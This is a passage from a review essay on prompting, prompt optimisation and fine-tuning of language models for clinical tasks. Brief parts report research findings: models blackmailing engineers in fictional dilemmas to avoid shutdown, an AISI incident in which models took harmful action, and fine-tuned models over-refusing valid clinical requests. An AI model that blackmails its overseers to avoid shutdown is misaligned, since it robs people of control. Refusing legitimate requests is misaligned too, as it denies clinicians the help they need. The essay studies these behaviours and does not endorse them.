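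Part of this effect came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, rather than what it would have written. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this scoring with using a second language model to judge whether written answers were right. They tested 12 prompt templates on a set of school science questions. Under the older scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

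The averages are steadier, but individual answers still change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 doctoral-level science questions under all 12 templates. The answers were always right or always wrong for only 52% of the questions. Gemma-2 is a small model and was probably guessing on many of them, but a user would still have seen its answers change.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. It changed the questions in four ways that kept their meaning and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each.

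| Model | Typos and spacing | Paraphrases | Average of all four kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote them and may have made some questions clearer. Typos harmed every model. The high average for Llama 3.1 8B came mainly from adding stray characters around the prompt and adding text such as a persona.

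Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard errors when it reasoned before answering, more than any other leading setup in the comparison. Reasoning models seem to perform consistently across different prompts when there are no typos. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The prompt was either a plain question, an expert persona with a method to follow, or an instruction to reply with a single letter. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to any model, though the best ones scored 97–99% and had little room to improve.

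### Politeness, tips and threats

*Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, shows that a prompt can matter a great deal for a single question but hardly at all on average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

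GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with the other prompt, and another question 63 points less often. The standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance cannot explain either result. But the differences cancelled out over all 198 questions, and GPT-4o did about equally well with both prompts. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with "Please" under one of three scoring standards.

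The measured effect of an instruction about answer format also depended on those standards. Under the strictest, which required a model to answer a question correctly all 100 times, removing the instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1. When 51 correct answers out of 100 were enough, removing it made no significant difference to either model. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent on questions they could usually answer correctly, which is valuable to a clinician who asks only once.

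The third report in the series, from 2025, tested prompts that threatened the model or offered it money. According to the summary in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, neither approach significantly improved results on difficult tests. Results on individual questions again varied dramatically with the prompt, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. A doctor who tries two wordings on one patient's case may therefore see a striking improvement that doesn't carry over to the next patient.

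### The clickBrick study

In *clickBrick prompt engineering*, Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026) systematically tested prompts on psychiatric records from a hospital in Dresden. Two models read the admission notes of 100 patients and decided whether each of 12 kinds of symptom was present. The researchers began with a plain question, such as "Does the patient show symptoms of depression?", and added "bricks" one at a time: a professional role, a definition of the symptom, labelled examples and a request to think step by step.

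The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients with a symptom whom the model identifies and the share of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. Guessing scores 50%. In a second test, they used the extracted symptoms to predict the discharge diagnoses of 1,692 patients.

| Task | Model | Comparison | Balanced accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
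| Finding symptoms | Llama 3.1 70B | Worst prompt to best | 56.2% to 82.8% | 26.5 |
| Finding symptoms | Llama 3.1 70B | Baseline question to best | 76.4% to 82.8% | 6.3 |
| Predicting diagnoses | Llama 3.1 70B | Worst prompt to best | 71.9% to 76.2% | 4.3 |
| Predicting diagnoses | GPT-OSS-120B | Worst prompt to best | 74.7% to 76.4% | 1.7 |

(The first two gains differ slightly from the rounded percentages.)

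According to the paper's abstract, clickBrick improved Llama's results by 19 to 36 points, depending on the symptom. Those figures compare the best prompt with the worst, so they measure how much damage a bad prompt can do. In 5 of the 12 domains, the researchers had deliberately filled the worst prompt with typing errors. The best prompt beat a plain question by 6.3 points on average, which is the more relevant figure for a clinic that already asks one. For GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model trained to reason, the best prompt beat the plain question only for depression.

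No single prompt was best in every domain. Chain-of-thought prompting gave Llama its highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 domains, but a prompt with three examples was more accurate on aggression and self-harm, and the plain question was best for suicidality. A more elaborate prompt that asked the model to reflect on its reasoning was the least accurate in three domains. Verhees and colleagues could not derive a general rule from these results. Chai and Zomorrodi's results were similarly mixed, as their prompting method helped with choosing tests but hurt performance on treatment.

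Even the 6.3 points may be too generous, because the researchers chose the best prompts and measured their accuracy on the same 100 notes.

### How luck picks a winner

Suppose a hospital tests 20 prompts on 200 cases, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each measured score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

By chance, some prompts will score above 70% and others below. If their errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 76%, but this 6-point gain will disappear on new patients.

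The prompts' errors are rarely independent, since all 20 prompts are tested on the same cases and a confusing note may cause errors with most of them. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 3 points.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used SkillOpt, a program that repeatedly edits a page of instructions for a model and keeps an edit only if the score improves. After 20 rounds on 50 mathematics problems, the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash had risen by 6.0 points, but the gain on new problems was 0.4 points. They also simulated 20 rounds in which no edit made any real difference, and the best result still showed a median gain of 6.2 points.

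Luck can also make a model look more sensitive to prompts than it is. On the 77 questions of one law school test, a small model in Ku's experiment scored 53.2% with the plain question and 70.1% when told to reply with a single letter. The differences among its three prompts were statistically significant (p = 0.010). On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the model scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts. With eight models in the experiment, the chance that at least one would show so strong an effect by luck was about 8%.

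The remedy is a held-out test set of labelled cases not used to choose the prompt. The chosen prompt's score on these cases is an unbiased but imprecise estimate of its accuracy. With 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900. Comparing two prompts on the same cases can take fewer, because errors that both prompts make cancel out.

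Labelling takes a lot of work in medicine. For clickBrick, three raters judged 12 symptoms in each of 100 notes, which comes to 3,600 judgements. A held-out set of 900 notes would have taken another 32,400. The raters often disagreed, especially about whether patients were a danger to themselves, so more labels would not have removed all the uncertainty. A held-out set also gives an unbiased result only once, because if the researchers revise the prompt after seeing the score and test it again, they have started using the held-out cases to choose the prompt.

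### Automatic search

Software can now do much of the search for a good prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used prompt optimiser that uses a language model to analyse its own failures and rewrite the prompt. The optimiser needs a starting prompt, a scoring rule, and labelled cases split into training and validation sets.

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation case.
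2. It picks a prompt from the pool to improve. A prompt is eligible if it has the best score so far on at least one validation case and no other prompt is better overall in the sense of matching it everywhere and beating it somewhere. Prompts that lead on more cases have a higher chance of selection.
3. The model attempts a few training cases with that prompt. GEPA records its reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
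4. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. GEPA tries the new version on the same few cases. If the score improves, it tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, and returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The selection rule in step 2 preserves useful ideas from weak prompts. A prompt that solves only four cases out of ten stays in the pool if it is the only prompt that solves one of them, and a later version may combine its advice with that of a stronger prompt. With Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always revised the current best prompt.

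Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation, the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 attempts per task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000.

This is a strong result for prompting, but the starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. In one task, the model had to search for a second document after reading a summary of the first. Its starting prompt said only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". GEPA's version explained that the second search should look for whatever the first had missed. On that task, GEPA gained 20 points and reinforcement learning gained 1. On the AIME mathematics problems, where the task needs little explanation, reinforcement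 learning gained 10.7 points and GEPA 4.7. This suggests that GEPA helps most when a task needs explaining, while changing the weights did more for mathematical skill.

A weak starting prompt can exaggerate the benefit of an optimiser. *ESPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B scored 15% on school arithmetic with a deliberately poor prompt, 35% after GEPA and 91% after a rival optimiser. The model had been giving its answers in a format the scoring did not expect, and the rival fixed this more completely than GEPA, so the 76-point gain does not show an equal improvement in arithmetic.

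Giummarra and colleagues later tested GEPA on held-out questions. In competition mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from presenting its answers in a complete form that the scoring program could read. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt.

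### Whether optimised prompts transfer

A prompt that works on only one model is no longer useful when a hospital changes models. In the one case Agrawal and colleagues tested, prompts transferred well to a different model. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Beyond the Answer*. They tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried them on three other models, where the tuned prompts were rarely the best. But the scores move in steps of 1/36, so each test apparently had only 36 problems. When a handwritten prompt beat the tuned one on another model, the difference was a single problem. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the tuned prompts beat the best handwritten ones by at most one problem.

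The most thorough test of transfer used chess puzzles. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six optimisers on eight models and measured the results on 559 held-out puzzles. Four models improved significantly, by at most 7.6 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, no optimiser raised the average score, and one that added worked examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

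When the best prompts were tried on other models, 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and 2 made no difference. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven other models worse, while a prompt tuned for one of the weakest models helped all seven others, by up to 3.1 points. Better scores on chess puzzles also did not lead to significantly better moves in actual play.

Results are somewhat more encouraging in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), which covers questions about images, including CT scans and X-rays. Prompts that one optimiser had tuned on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that a rival method had tuned directly on the target model. The best prompt was still the one that the first optimiser had tuned on the target.

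A tuned prompt helps a new model more often than it hurts, so it is too strong to say that gains do not carry over between models. Reusing a prompt on a new task looks riskier, judging by the results on psychiatric symptoms and chess games. In either case, the user cannot tell in advance whether a particular prompt will transfer.

Automation has made the search for a good prompt cheap. The whole chess study, with 141 optimisation runs, cost about $800. But chess puzzles come with solutions, whereas in a clinic someone has to supply the right answers. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used most of its attempts to score prompts against the validation set, and only 79 to 737 on the training cases it learned from. An optimiser can write the prompts, but a hospital that replaces its model still needs clinicians to label enough new cases to check that the old prompt works.

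## Instructions about conduct and character

A hospital may also use a prompt to control how a model behaves, such as by telling it to write plainly, keep answers short, speak kindly to patients and send anyone with chest pain to a doctor. Unlike "You are an expert neurologist", such an instruction contains nearly everything the model needs to follow it. Any current chatbot can write a short answer on request. The claim that many failures are baseline deficits is therefore much weaker for conduct than for medical knowledge. Most conduct failures are failures of reliability, in which the model follows an instruction in one reply but not in another.

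### Expert personas, refusals and accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six open models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing. The other four described a way of behaving, such as that of a critic or a "safety monitor". Each persona came in three lengths, from about 5 to 150 tokens.

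The researchers used three kinds of test. MT-Bench has 80 two-part requests, such as to draft an email, and a second model grades the replies from 1 to 10. The multiple-choice test MMLU measures knowledge. Three sets of harmful requests measure how often a model refuses. The table compares five of the models without a persona and with the persona that best matched each task.

| Model | MT-Bench score | MMLU accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
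|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 to 7.53 | 71.7% to 69.0% | 60.3% to 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 to 7.16 | 59.8% to 58.4% | 85.5% to 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 to 7.46 | 68.4% to 46.3% | 52.9% to 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B (reasoning model) | 6.51 to 6.73 | 53.1% to 50.5% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 6.78 to 6.73 | 52.6% to 34.4% | 0.0% to 0.0% |

Personas made the three ordinary models refuse more harmful requests and lowered all five models' scores on the knowledge test. Hu and colleagues explain both effects by when in training a model learns each behaviour. Models learn tone, format and refusal when developers train them to follow instructions, and a persona strengthens these habits. They learn most facts earlier, and the persona interferes with recalling them.

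The results do not fully fit this explanation. Expert personas lowered Mistral's scores in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play. The largest loss of knowledge also looks suspicious. Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the persona for those questions was only a "genuinely helpful assistant". The test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, and Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can greatly exaggerate a prompt's effect. The smaller losses are more believable, since the Wharton School also found that personas lowered accuracy more readily than they raised it.

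The safety gains were measured only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. These tests don't measure whether a model would still answer a toxicologist who needs to know a lethal dose.

The two reasoning models refused almost nothing, whichever persona they were given. Their developers had fine-tuned them on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Hu and colleagues think this erased the original models' safety training. If so, the models had no tendency to refuse that a persona could strengthen. But twelve personas are a small sample of possible prompts, and a direct instruction to refuse might have worked better.

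### Caution and empathy in clinical answers

*Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five cases in May and June 2025. The cases ranged from a simple urinary infection to a family's dispute over a feeding tube for an 89-year-old with dementia. Each model answered each case once with each of six prompts, giving 90 responses.

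Six clinicians scored the responses without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. The maximum was 110 points: 25 each for diagnosis, ethical reasoning and safety, 20 for communication and empathy, and 15 for usefulness and freedom from bias. The table shows four of the prompts.

| Prompt | Total (of 110) | Safety (of 25) | Communication and empathy (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for step-by-step analysis | 64.8 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
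| Consider what a team of professionals would say | 69.8 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| Consider all risks before recommending anything | 72.1 | 20.3 | 10.2 |
| Reflect on your own biases and uncertainty | 73.2 | 19.2 | 10.8 |

The reflective prompt produced the 13.0% gain and the top score of 66.5% mentioned earlier. The prompt about risks produced the largest gain in any one category, 4.2 points for safety, so the models did respond to its instructions.

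Communication and empathy scored lowest. The paper reports a ceiling of 54% of the maximum, although its results show 55.5% for the team prompt. These low scores are weak evidence that instructions cannot produce empathy, because none of the six prompts asked for kindness and the cases called for clinical analysis, not a message to a patient. By contrast, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, cite a review of ten studies in which raters found AI replies to patients more empathetic than physicians', by about one standard deviation.

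Critical safety concerns appeared in 11 of the 90 responses. The paper reports a rate of 16.2% for the plain request and 8.9% for the prompt about risks, a reduction of 45%. But each prompt had only 15 responses, so the difference is about one response. Neither percentage equals a whole number of responses out of 15, and the paper does not explain why.

A general request for caution may also fail to produce the particular warning a patient needs. In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, five models answered 42 questions from the public under a prompt that stressed safety, and 199 of the 210 answers met the safety criterion. The 11 failures came from three questions, and all five models failed the one about getting out of bed soon after the operation. Most of these answers left out safety limits or did not adapt them to the patient.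 The study did not test the models without the prompt, so the prompt's contribution is unclear.

### Refusing a mistaken request

A patient might ask a model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, without knowing that they are the same drug. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 requests based on this kind of mistake. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with every request.

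The researchers then added permission to refuse and a cue to recall the facts about the drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. This short instruction corrected most of a serious fault because the models already knew enough to recognise the mistake. It helped smaller models less. Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without correctly explaining what was wrong.

Fine-tuning on 300 such requests had a stronger effect. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. The fine-tuned models also refused more requests containing mistakes about singers, writers and places. But they refused some valid requests too. GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20, and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance between safety and usefulness, but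 clinicians may disagree if the software refuses a quarter or more of their valid requests.

### How instructions fade in long conversations

An instruction at the start of a conversation makes up a shrinking share of the context as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and suggested fading attention as a cause. The model's own replies may add to the drift, because each reply that breaks the instruction becomes an example for the next.

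In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected instructions from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models over 50 turns. Another model judged whether each reply followed every instruction in force.

| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy, first turn to last | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
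| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Part of the 63% fall comes from the models having three instructions to follow at the end instead of one. But after receiving the three instructions one at a time, the models also did worse than when they received all three together.

When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, so some models may no longer have had the original instruction. Dropped turns cannot explain the last row of the table, where every instruction in force was at most 15 turns old. The models evidently could fail to follow an instruction that was still in their context.

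Most of these models were small, and newer ones often do better. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives retention scores for seven models in long dialogues. Six scored between 90.4% and 100%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4%. In one dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write as a formal Victorian correspondent. It did so for eight turns, then switched to modern, casual English after an emotional message from the user. The same pattern appeared in 71% of the role failures the researchers sampled.

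Emotional messages are common in medicine. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes related work in which models drifted from their assistant character, particularly in long conversations with vulnerable users. A short test with calm questions could easily miss this drift.

A user can also talk a model out of a correct answer, and the risk grows with each wrong suggestion. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) suggested wrong options to models over several turns of medical questions. Llama 3 70B lost 17 to 29 percentage points compared with single-turn answering, and Qwen 3 32B lost 40 to 60.

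Repeating the instruction is a simple remedy. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 followed its instructions throughout, while Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns and met it again after a reminder on the fourth. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level but then fell faster than before. A hospital could have its software add the most important rules to every message.

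### Too many rules at once

Adding a rule for every past mistake can make a prompt less effective. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them in 60% of replies with 10 rules, 13% with 40 and under 2% with 80.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many very simple rules GPT-4o mini could follow at once. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules, but it could handle only about half as many when every word needed replacing.

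GPT-4o mini is an old model, and clinical rules are harder to apply than word swaps. Kutomanov also reviews tests with other models and more natural instructions. In one of them, the share of replies that broke no rule fell nearly to zero by 80 rules for all five models, whatever the list's format. A hospital could easily overlook the problem if it relied on a model to check replies. In another test, with ten instructions, a model acting as judge rated 65.7% of replies as following all of them, but a program that checked each rule passed only 21.3%.

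### Training conduct into the weights

Some harmful conduct persists even when the prompt makes the harm clear. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling a model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of harmful action.

Developers can instead train a model to behave in a certain way by default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or secretly harmful. To create the training data, they first prompted a stronger model with about ten statements describing a character and had it answer questions in that character. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to prefer these answers to its own. Finally, they fine-tuned the small model on text it had written about itself and conversations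 it had held with itself in character.

Researchers tested the characters by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Characters created by a prompt often gave way to the usual helpful assistant, while trained characters held up best on average. But a character that withstands an attempt to break it may also withstand a legitimate request to change it, whereas a hospital can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

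Hu and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of prompts and training in a method called PRISM.

1. The model writes questions suited to each persona.
2. It answers every question with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers in both orders, and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times.
4. The researchers train a small gate to predict from a question whether the persona would help.
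5. They use LoRA to train the model to give the winning answers without the persona text. When the gate is closed, the original weights answer alone.

PRISM raised Qwen's MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left its MMLU score unchanged, because the gate stayed closed for about 94% of the knowledge questions. But the written persona was better than PRISM at getting all three ordinary models to refuse harmful requests. Llama refused 62.0% of them with the persona and 52.9% with PRISM, which was no more than the original model refused.

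Trained conduct can fade as well. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained control that makes a model follow an instruction more strongly. Its effect outlasted that of an ordinary prompt when the instruction was given only once, but it still weakened over ten turns. Training on longer conversations raised its score at the tenth turn from 0.75 to at least 1.33. When the researchers restated the instruction every turn, combining the prompt with the trained control worked best.

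How well training carries over to new situations depends on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though the training cases were very different from the test. Training directly on cases like the test worked less well. The paper reports that after such direct training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The researchers suspect that the advice training worked better because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

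Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The outcome can also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values because they had previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. A hospital that fine-tunes a commercial model usually does not know what such documents contained, so it cannot safely assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

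## Changing the weights instead

According to the argument against prompting, a baseline deficit requires new weights or new information. Fine-tuning changes the weights and often raises a model's scores. The training may have taught the model something it lacked, or it may have made the model better at using what it already knew, which is a form of elicitation, as prompting is.

### What the two kinds of fine-tuning reward

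*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) describes a case that could serve as a training example. A 22-year-old man's lips and tongue swell badly after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash. The history suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited lack of a blood protein, for which the most effective treatment on the list is fresh frozen plasma. Llama 3.3 70B chose epinephrine, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction.

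| Part of the training pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt, x | The case, followed by "Which of the following is the most effective therapy for this patient?" |
| Preferred answer, y⁺ | Fresh frozen plasma |
| Rejected answer, y⁻ | Epinephrine |

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the prompt and the preferred answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(next token of y⁺ | x, earlier tokens of y⁺, weights),

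where the sum runs over the tokens of the preferred answer. If the model gives the whole answer a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. Raising the probability to 50% reduces it to 0.7. The method rewards imitation of the reference answer, and nothing in the formula marks epinephrine as a particularly tempting mistake.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses all three parts. It usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and keeps a frozen copy of that model as a reference. For any answer y, let

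r(y) = log [P(y | x, new weights) / P(y | x, reference weights)].

The loss is then

L = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of plasma while halving that of epinephrine, the loss falls to 0.41. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers than the reference model had, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further.

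Both formulas push the model to give the preferred answer without measuring whether it has the knowledge to justify that answer. This matters later for false statements.

### Five clinical tests with two small models

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the best resulting version of each with DPO.

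The clinical reasoning questions came from board exams and covered diagnosis and treatment, with the answer options removed so that the models had to produce the answer themselves. The training set had 4,095 questions and the test set had 410, and at least two physicians graded each answer. The rejected answer in each DPO pair was one of the original wrong options, picked at random.

The other tasks were summarising a discharge note in two or three sentences, sorting patients' messages by urgency and by who should reply, and recognising a possible urinary infection. The last task had an explicit rule that the patient must have both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The classification scores are F1 scores, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and R is recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). A perfect score is 1.

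| Task | Model | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended board questions | Llama 3 8B | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mistral 7B | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries, graded 1 to 5 | Llama 3 8B | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral 7B | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
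| Urgency (F1) | Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Urinary infection (F1) | Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral on who should reply, and its results section gives 0.58.)

Supervised fine-tuning alone did not significantly change performance on either message-sorting task. DPO did not improve performance on the urinary infection task, where supervised fine-tuning had already brought both models close to a perfect score. Mistral's urgency score fell slightly at both stages, but not significantly.

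Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word associations, which are enough for a task with a clear rule, and that DPO's contrasting answers help with vaguer criteria. They did not test this explanation. The DPO models also had more training, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra supervised fine-tuning. For the summaries, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred versions and graded the results, so the tuned models may have gained marks partly by learning to write like GPT-4.

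The study shows that fine-tuning helps these small models, but it has no arm with engineered prompts, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning beats prompting. Llama's starting score of 7% probably understates its medical knowledge. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3 8B outscored a medical model with 70 billion weights on a leaderboard of medical questions. Some of the jump to 28% may therefore have come from learning what kind of answer the graders wanted, which a few worked examples in the prompt might also have conveyed. About four thousand training questions can hardly cover the medicine in 410 new ones, and after training, both models still got at least 60% of the board questions wrong.

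### Which method won on which clinical task

The review by Patel and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks. Of its 35 studies, 17 used retrieval, 7 used fine-tuning and 11 combined methods in a hybrid system.

Fine-tuning did best on narrow tasks with labelled examples, though the number of examples varied widely. One team tuned GPT-4o on 20 electrocardiograms to detect a weakly pumping heart. The tuned model was 79.9% accurate, better than the average clinician but worse than a conventional image network built for the task (89.1%). Another team tuned GPT-3 on 350 visits to rural clinics, and its diagnoses of children were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for paediatricians. A third team used data on 274,348 people to predict depression.

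Retrieval did best on questions that a guideline answers, such as the cardiology questions above. Hybrids scored highest on complex tasks. One hybrid combined fine-tuning with structured emergency notes and other software tools to distinguish strokes from other conditions. It was right in 99.0% of cases from its development data, but in 95.5% and 79.1% of cases from two outside groups of patients. A hospital that buys a tuned model would also be using it on patients from outside the development data.

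The hybrids, the retrieval systems and the tuned models mostly attempted different tasks, so these results are not a direct comparison of the methods. Patel and colleagues considered the studies too varied to pool.

The review's claim that prompting has limits is based on two studies, one on cancer treatment and one on emergency care, and both tested retrieval systems. The review excluded studies of models that used neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, so it could not include a trial of prompting alone.

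### Tuning against retrieval on the same questions

A direct comparison needs the same model, questions and prompt throughout. Buskila (2026) came close to this in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The study tested Gemma 3 4B, a small general model from Google, and MedGemma 4B, its medically trained counterpart, on the MedQA test questions with and without retrieved passages.

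| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 percentage points, and retrieval made no significant difference to either model. But the retrieved passages were explanations written for a different set of exam questions, so many may not have contained the relevant information. MedQA also tests reasoning about a patient more than looking up facts.

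The result was different when the retrieved material fitted the task. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on their own knowledge. With the source material in the context, neither the experts nor the AI judges found a significant difference between the two models. Medical training seems to have improved recall, which mattered less once the facts were in the context.

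### Medical training and reasoning training

Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models, from 1 billion weights up to the leading commercial systems of mid-2025. Most of the questions came from sets that earlier models had found hard. Two other sets tested whether a model could resist a familiar but wrong pattern (MedARC-QA) and whether it could recognise the limits of its own knowledge (MetaMedQA). The researchers also removed the option letters and asked for the full text of the answer. The table compares four open models built on Llama with OpenAI's o3.

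| Model | Extra training | Hard MedQA questions | MetaMedQA | MedARC-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 23.0% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 16.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Meditron3 70B | Medical | 21.7% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Reasoning | 33.3% | 19.0% | 36.0% |
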